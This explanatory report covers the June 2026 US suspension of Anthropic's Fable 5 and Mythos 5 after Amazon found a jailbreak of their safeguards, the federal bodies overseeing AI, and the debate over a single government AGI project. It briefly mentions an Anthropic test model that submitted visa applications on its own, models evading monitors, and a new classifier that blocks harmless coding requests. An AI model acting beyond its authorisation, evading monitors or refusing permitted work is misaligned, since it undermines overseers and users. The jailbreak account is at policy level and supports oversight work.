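Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour,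 while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

### Two earlier disputes

Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The company refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in two courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that in August a California judge set aside a designation made under one statute, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another made under a different statute. The appeals judges ruled that only Anthropic's conduct mattered, though they did not doubt its intentions, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

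The other dispute concerned foreign access to an earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how officials approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic ended the company's access when asked, but the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

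A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the June order (*They screwed us*, 2026). But Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and that gave Anthropic's supporters reason to suspect retaliation, though it does not show that he influenced the decision.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. It also says that the government explicitly approved the release. The other testers' reports do not appear to be public.

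Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way past some of the safeguards. On 11 June, during a call about something else, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

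On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

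Lutnick signed the order, but it is less clear who made the decision. The Decoder reports that Bessent was leading the response to Mythos and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called the White House meeting about the warnings. According to PBS, President Trump agreed with the concerns before his team imposed the restrictions. The departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review export licence applications, did not have to approve the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export bureau, told a House committee in July that this kind of order needs no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

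### The government's account and Anthropic's

Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* notes that Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest official explanation in a post on X. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a serious jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials described the order as a last resort and argued that Mythos was more capable than any other model on the market, so a breach of its safeguards mattered more.

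The government may have had other evidence. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. Kessler testified that the order was based on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Any evaluation CAISI made before the order does not appear to be public.

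Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of it. In the company's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

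If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could get elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. But Anthropic had an obvious stake in the result. In its 12 June statement, it said only that minor flaws had been discovered, and it did not mention the exploit code until 18 days later.

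Anthropic and officials were partly addressing different questions. Anthropic described what the jailbreak had unlocked so far, while officials were also worried about what someone might unlock next in a model with stronger capabilities behind its safeguards. Retesting Amazon's prompts on weaker models answers only the first question.

The order was poorly suited to the problem, even as the government described it. It left American citizens legally free to use the jailbreak. It also covered Mythos 5, although a way round Fable 5's safeguards would have given Mythos 5 users little, because their version already had fewer safeguards. The earlier dispute over foreign access may explain why officials included Mythos 5.

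### How the order ended

Anthropic negotiated and does not appear to have filed a formal appeal. Its technical staff met officials in Washington within days. Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June. They asked what evidence he had, what would persuade him to lift the order and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its service on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, before the court could have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

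On 26 June Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain partners to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 stayed offline. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day.

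By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said in a post that the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

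Officials could say the order made Anthropic fix a fault it had dismissed, while Anthropic could say it patched a minor problem to end a damaging dispute. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI found the old safeguards that strong, it is hard to see why the government had to remove the model, but Anthropic is also the source for this finding.

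### How using a model can count as an export

Export law covers technical knowledge as well as goods. If an American company shows controlled technology to a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a deemed export. The rule exempts permanent residents of the United States.

The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The June order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

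The legal difficulty is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Giving someone a model's weights would probably qualify, because the weights are the working model. But Fable 5 users never receive the weights; they send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

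Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on huge numbers of its answers. The essay casts doubt on this argument because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests arguing instead that some individual answers might be controlled technology, such as information needed to build cyberattack tools. That argument would support blocking dangerous answers more easily than blocking every use of the model.

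The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, but his order applied to citizens of every foreign country. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein still considered the order's legal basis plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground".

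### Powers over development

Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they would be a clumsy way to direct how a company builds it. The Defense Production Act of 1950, the source of Operation Warp Speed's priority ratings, is better suited to that. It lets the President require companies to accept national defence orders and fill them first. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which might include chips or data centre space. Other parts of the Act let the government finance new production capacity and demand information from industry. President Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on the Act.

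A President could try to use these powers to make a laboratory put government work ahead of its customers' work. It is less certain that he could make the laboratory train a new model or remove a model's safeguards. The regulations generally let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, so a court would have to decide whether Claude without its restrictions was a different product. Congress must renew most of the Act periodically, and none of the Act's current powers plainly allows the President to take over a company.

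The Supreme Court set the main limit on such takeovers in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to stop steel production, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do this. Justice Black wrote that the power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered allowing seizures in labour disputes and decided against it.

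Justice Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence on later cases than the majority opinion. He wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. Seizing an AI laboratory without a statute would therefore be very hard to defend. The June order was easier to defend because Lutnick cited statutes, but the citations help only if those statutes cover the use of a model.

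In 1952 the Defense Production Act contained a power to requisition property, which lapsed the following year. Truman's lawyers called its procedure too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. He chose to act without the safeguards Congress had attached to the power, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

*Youngstown* does not stop a company from agreeing to government control. Anthropic promised early access while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market, and no court had to approve those promises.

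### Speed, error detection and accountability

The order shows how quickly the government could correct what it saw as a mistake. Both models were offline the day after Jassy's call and less than five hours after Lutnick's letter. Restoring general access took just over 18 days, which is slow for a system where one warning can stop a product.

Suspending the models first was still defensible if officials believed the danger was real, because Anthropic could switch the models back on, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a bank. The shutdown also took a tool away from people defending computer systems, as CEPA stressed. European politicians concluded that their countries should not depend on technology that Washington could switch off.

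Amazon's warning showed the value of another reviewer. Its researchers used a different approach and found a jailbreak that thousands of hours of earlier testing had apparently not prevented. Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem. But finding a jailbreak is weak evidence that a model is too dangerous to release. If every model has narrow jailbreaks, as Anthropic and many security experts believe, a rule of recalling any model with a jailbreak would block safe and dangerous models alike. Officials needed to know how much this jailbreak added to what attackers could already do.

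The order did worst on accountability. Anthropic received no written reasons that it could answer. Commerce regulations allow appeals against many of the export bureau's decisions, but the under secretary who runs the bureau hears them. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts the department's decisions from the main statute that people use to challenge federal agencies in court. A challenger can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal powers, but such arguments take time. The steel companies won a final ruling exceptionally fast, in 55 days, but the June order lasted only 18 days.

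Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a process could still let officials suspend a model at once, provided it then required them to give written reasons within days, let an independent body repeat the test, and state what the developer had to fix.

In June there was no published standard for jailbreaks comparable to the FDA's for Covid-19 vaccines. Anthropic has since proposed scoring them by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easily others could find them. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, some of which sell models that the scale would apply to. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal"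 if they do not follow the voluntary review process that Trump created ten days before the order. His warning gives developers a strong reason to cooperate, but they still do not know how serious a jailbreak must be before officials will suspend a model.

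## Who holds authority over AI in the US government in late 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration set up several federal bodies to deal with AI, but none has any disclosed power to approve a training run or a model release. Officials had to base the June suspension of two Claude models on export law written for other purposes.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the federal AI programme most often compared to the Manhattan Project. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025. It applies AI to science and does not direct the companies that build frontier models. Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who runs it, wants to double, within a decade, the productivity of the roughly $1 trillion the country spends on research and development each year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026).

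The order makes the Energy Secretary responsible for carrying out the mission within his department and lets him appoint a senior official to run it day to day. It also required him to deliver a cybersecurity plan for the mission's data by late March 2026 and a working demonstration of its computing platform around the middle of the year, according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has general leadership of the mission, which means coordinating the other agencies and issuing guidance to them.

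Descriptions of the mission differ on who is in charge. NASA describes it as led by Kratsios's office, while FedScoop usually calls it an Energy Department programme. The department owns the national laboratories and built the platform, so Gil probably has more authority than the White House descriptions suggest.

The platform connects government supercomputers, laboratories and datasets with AI systems. Researchers might use it to propose and simulate experiments and analyse the results. Gil complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people focus too much on the AI and forget that it is "for science, for engineering".

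The Genesis Mission expanded quickly. The Energy Department published 26 national challenges in February 2026, and in March it offered $293 million to teams to work on them. In July Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in commitments across the government. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported 20 participating agencies, while the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported "more than 15". The Pentagon expected to contribute over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after. The list of challenges grew to 33, including faster design of weapons components.

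Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the Genesis Mission's partners. Industry partners have pledged $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. Gil can ask these companies for more help, but he has no authority over what they train or when they release it. Nobody in the mission has the power over a frontier developer that Groves had over the bomb programme.

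Congress has more control over the Genesis Mission than over frontier AI, because the mission depends on congressional funding. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft in November proposed capping funding for Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million. Gil told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding".

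Assessments after the first year were mostly based on inputs. Gil reported 297 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 proposals, and a consortium of about 70 organisations. Those numbers show that researchers want to take part, but it is far too early to tell whether science has become more productive.

The source of the Genesis Mission's funding is also disputed. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. Settling the question would require comparing each research programme's budget before and after the mission began.

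Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden science official, welcomed the new grants but worried about the President's proposal to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 55% (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). The cut would take the budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in one year. The $4.8 billion loss would be nearly as much as the whole commitment Kratsios announced in July, some of which covers more than one year.

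### Review before release

The voluntary 30-day access scheme in the executive order of 2 June 2026 comes closest to giving the government a review of models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to fall under the scheme. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), agencies had until 1 August to develop the classified tests used in that decision.

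The tests measure cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would seem to fall outside the scheme. Because the tests are classified, the public cannot check whether officials apply the same threshold to every company. The FDA avoided this problem by publishing its vaccine standard.

An earlier draft allowed the government more time, up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the final version, Newsday reported. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it, but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

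Lawyers and analysts disagree about how much the order changed. Ropes & Gray (2026) call it voluntary in form but see it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) suggests that taking part may become an industry norm. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a more "custodial" approach. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) gives a less favourable account, describing a policy focused on cybersecurity and national security instead of wider AI safety.

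All of these readings can be right, because officials still learn something from a voluntary review. But they learn least about the developers who worry them most if those developers decline to take part. No executive order published in 2026 appears to make pre-release review compulsory.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it makes voluntary agreements with developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards but does not regulate companies. The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and made it the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

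CAISI cannot demand a model, delay a release or withdraw a product, but it can influence officials who have such powers. A Commerce Secretary with no other technical advice would probably follow CAISI's, which would give its staff much of the real authority over the decision. Nobody outside the government can tell whether that happened before the June suspension. The Commerce Secretary ordered that suspension and CAISI is part of his department, so its staff might find it awkward to publish a result that contradicted him.

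### The Accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a pledge. It has four points and focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, which describes the policy as self-regulation. The administration calls the pledge an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. At the event Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop AI models and sell other companies' models to their cloud customers.

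Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, more accurately calls it "nonbinding".

Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and agreed on a timetable (CNA, 2026). By 31 December, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It should also announce by then how it will introduce internal controls, including controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

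Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but judging the quality of the audit will be much harder. The White House has not disclosed what the auditors must examine, whether they may publish what they find, or what happens if a company ignores them. Auditors are due to be in place a month before the minimum standards are, so they may have little to measure companies against in the first audits.

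The companies will also hire their own auditors, who could face pressure from their customers, as Thiokol did from NASA. The Accord has no equivalent of the Californian proposal to let the state assign the auditors.

The Accord might acquire some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so it could sue a company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned. The violation would be the false claim, however, so a company that honestly announced it was abandoning its audits would be much harder to pursue.

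### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as participants from outside the government.

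The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days from that date, until 12 February 2027, to give Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. It has also asked the President's science advisers to study cyber threats, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) notes that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

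Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and similar problems. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders then told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

The warning has weak legal backing. According to Hindustan Times, the charter proposes examining whether companies should have a legal duty to notify the government, which implies they do not generally have one now. California requires large developers to report critical incidents to the state, but a company that notified the Force late would not clearly have broken any federal rule.

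The Force has no disclosed regulatory power of its own, but its members have considerable power in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can investigate a company, and Hegseth has already declared one AI developer a supply-chain risk. A company cannot be sure whether refusing a request from the Force would have consequences elsewhere in the government. Officials may find this uncertainty useful, but it makes their influence hard to measure and even harder to challenge.

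Clayton may let the AI industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and American finance has a long history of self-regulation. Stockbrokers belong to an industry organisation that inspects them and can fine or expel them. But Congress gave the SEC authority over that organisation, so the SEC can reject its rules and overturn its penalties. Without a similar statute, an AI industry body could discipline only companies that agreed to accept its penalties.

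### The Justice Department and Congress

The Justice Department established its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead it, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). They coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, prevent investigations from interfering with one another, and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The memorandum emphasises misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters.

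Prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks them to, before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or agree a settlement. National Law Review (2026) finds no express requirement that the task force approve these steps, but expects the notifications to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another office to appeal to. In the approval model, the task force is now a second reviewer without a formal veto. Its ability to block a case in practice will depend on how willing prosecutors are to go ahead over its objections.

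The task force also absorbed an earlier group that Trump ordered in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. So it coordinates cases against AI misuse, helps the administration fight state AI rules, and advises on laws that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation". The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar mix of duties. The comparison is imperfect because the department does not build AI or depend on its commercial success, but the same officials could still have to weigh a prosecution against a policy of helping the industry.

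Congress could settle many of these questions by statute. In June, members of both parties circulated a discussion draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws, according to Pillsbury (2026). Congress had not enacted it by early December.

The November midterm elections may change oversight sooner than the law. Engadget expected the new Democratic majorities to investigate what technology companies had done over the previous two years. The new Congress meets in January, just after the Accord's first deadlines and a few weeks before the Force's report. Its committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, so they could demand answers to questions like those four members sent the Commerce Secretary in a June letter. But a licensing law would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and Trump has said that regulation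 should not stifle AI.

### Who can approve, review or stop a model

In the table below, "binding" means that the holder can enforce the power, "voluntary" means that the power depends on the developer's consent, and "absent" means that the power has no disclosed legal basis.

| Body | Approve a training run or release | Review it | Stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's managers | Binding | Binding, through internal teams | Binding |
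| NSA and other agencies under the June order | Absent | Voluntary, before release | Absent |
| CAISI | Absent | Voluntary | Absent |
| Commerce Department's export bureau | Binding for foreign access, absent for training | Binding when a company needs a licence | Binding for foreign access, on disputed legal grounds |
| Auditors and board committees under the Accord | Absent | Voluntary | Absent |
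| Super Intelligence Force | Absent | Voluntary, through incident reports | Absent |
| Justice Department | Absent | Binding when it investigates a suspected offence | Binding through the courts, if someone has broken the law |
| Congress | Absent without a new law | Binding, through subpoenas | Absent without a new law |
| Genesis Mission | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The export bureau's power over foreign access can give it control over a whole release, as happened in June. A company that had verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans under the same order.

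Federal control is weakest over training. A developer can start its largest training run ever without federal permission, and the only federal powers in the table that could apply directly to the run are those to investigate or prosecute a crime. The table omits the Defense Production Act because it is uncertain how far a President could use the Act to direct a training run.

### The case for one coordinating body

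When Trump signed the December 2025 order on state AI laws, he argued that companies need "a central source of approval" and cannot go to California, New York and elsewhere for it, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reported. The federal government had the same problem six months later, in the June dispute, when Anthropic heard from several parts of the administration. It is still not clear which official made the decision. A coordinating body could at least give a developer one answer and make one person responsible for it.

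Collecting incident reports in one place, which nobody did for nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, could also make errors easier to detect. If five AI companies each saw a model evade the same kind of monitor twice in a year, each might treat its two cases as flukes, but an official who saw all ten would have good reason to look for a common cause.

The Force's critics doubt that coordination is enough. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity. Both are Democrats and had political reasons to object, but the published details support them. The Force will get early access to information about dangerous models and serious failures, but it has no known duty to use it. Its reported charter does not require it to respond to a warning by a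 deadline, alert other companies with the same flaw, or explain publicly why it took no action.

Secrecy makes this problem worse. Clayton's main job is running the intelligence agencies, which routinely classify information, and the White House has not released detailed information about the Force. The Atomic Energy Commission was at least required by law to keep a committee of Congress informed, and it still tried to withhold bad news.

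Six companies have met the officials who will recommend standards for advanced models, while smaller developers have no comparable forum. Trump said the Force would also consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. This would help if those groups see the proposals before officials settle them.

The Force's defenders can reply that it is temporary and only two months old. Writing legal duties before anyone knows what typical AI incidents look like could produce bad definitions that are hard to change. That is a good reason to delay detailed rules, but a duty to acknowledge each report and publish a summary without the company's name would need very few definitions.

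Aviation offers a model for incident reporting. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator pays for the system but has NASA run it, because people are more candid with an organisation that cannot punish them. The Super Intelligence Force's incident-reporting system, by contrast, belongs to a group whose leaders include the chairman of the FTC, and companies may hesitate to tell him about their mistakes.

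## Arguments for and against a single government AGI project

Several American companies are competing to build the most capable AI model. Some people want to replace this competition with a single government-directed project, because they doubt that private companies can protect the technology from spies or should control it. Critics worry about giving one organisation so much power, and about who would notice its mistakes.

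### What the proposals would centralise

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in June 2024. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture that worked for the Defense Department as Boeing does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. Government officials would replace the companies' chief executives in command.

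Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting a single government AGI project, but he also thinks it is the only sane option for superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. He argues that no start-up could withstand Chinese espionage, and that competing laboratories would struggle to agree on a pause to solve a safety problem. He is not confident that the government would do the job well. He also wants more oversight than Groves faced on the Manhattan Project, and says Congress should be kept informed and the Senate should confirm key officials.

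In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). Hyperdimensional, a policy newsletter, described the Commission as well respected in Washington, but The Obsolete Newsletter called its evidence "threadbare".

The Commission's measures were more modest than the name suggests. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. According to MeriTalk, it also wanted the Pentagon to give AI development a DX rating, the highest priority for scarce supplies. Groves also depended on money and priority, but neither measure requires companies to merge, and the same managers could continue to approve each training run.

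*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Most of the energy, defence and security experts interviewed doubted that the government could run a frontier AI project day to day. Harris and Harris therefore propose a partnership in which companies do the research and one department, probably Energy, supervises it. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI, because investors have little reason to fund them. Investors would keep funding more capable models and would profit from any that the project could safely sell.

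### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares a single Western project with several. A single project would stop Western companies from racing each other, giving them less reason to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation can restrain separate companies. Competitors also examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible, which a monopoly has less reason to do.

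A single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. A longer lead would leave more time to pause at a dangerous stage, so speeding up early could allow more caution later. Suppose the United States leads by 12 months and gains six by pooling its chips, but loses two to bureaucracy. If China responds by pooling its own chips and gains five months, the American lead shrinks to 11. If China gains only one, the lead grows to 15. Even a longer lead may not produce a pause, because it would be politically hard to stop a project created to beat China.

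Theft involves a similar trade-off. A single project has fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. If three companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing their model weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single project with the same defences would face only a 10% chance. But it would also be a more valuable target than any of the three companies, and if it drew enough additional attacks to raise its risk above 27%, centralising would make theft more likely.

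Forethought expects China to be among the most capable and most motivated attackers. Centralising AGI development is therefore more likely to keep model weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China.

A single site is also easier to sabotage. A special forces operator told Harris and Harris that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large data centre, and the centre's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months. An operator also thought that simple additions could block the cheapest versions of the attack. But intelligence specialists thought a project could not safely spread its computing across several states, because the links between distant campuses would be too vulnerable. If one of several developers lost its main site, the others could continue, whereas a single project might be delayed by half a year.

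Forethought considers concentrated power the greatest danger of a single project. The project would have more resources than any current competitor, and no rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, so each would be less independent of the other. A few people might then use the AI to seize power, perhaps after secretly training it to be loyal to them.

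Aschenbrenner thinks private development is the greater threat to democracy, because a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He points out that the American military could already seize power, but that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented it. This argument assumes that the government would still need people to carry out its orders. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) notes that AGI could automate much of policing, intelligence work and military power. AI systems trained to obey might carry out illegal orders that officers could refuse.

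### What the case against centralising depends on

Forethought considers it very unclear whether centralising AGI development would help. It tentatively guesses that centralising would do more harm than good, because nobody has shown what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the limits placed on it. Competing companies have to offer their services to survive, whereas a monopoly would do so only because of a policy, which its leaders or the government could change.

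That guess also requires the benefits of centralising to be small. Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the weights. They also expect that regulation can control the worst racing between Western companies and that the government can secure several companies at once. If any of these expectations is wrong, a single project looks better.

The expectation about regulation looks weaker than it did in 2024. Two years later, federal review before release and the September 2026 Accord are both voluntary. This does not prove that regulation is infeasible, since Congress could still pass a binding law, but a comparison between a single project and well-regulated companies assumes regulation that the United States does not yet have.

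The case for a single project also depends on the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Forethought puts this chance below 10%. Suppose a single project would cut it by a fifth but add three percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Centralising would then increase the overall risk if the chance of an AI catastrophe started at 10%, because it would remove two percentage points and add three, but would reduce the overall risk if that chance started at 50%, because it would remove ten points and add three.

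Pessimism about AI is a reason to support a single project only if that project would be safer than the alternatives. Barnett and Scher think that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, and they doubt that a national project would prevent this. They think a project rushing to beat China would have little time for caution, and that problems would be harder to notice.

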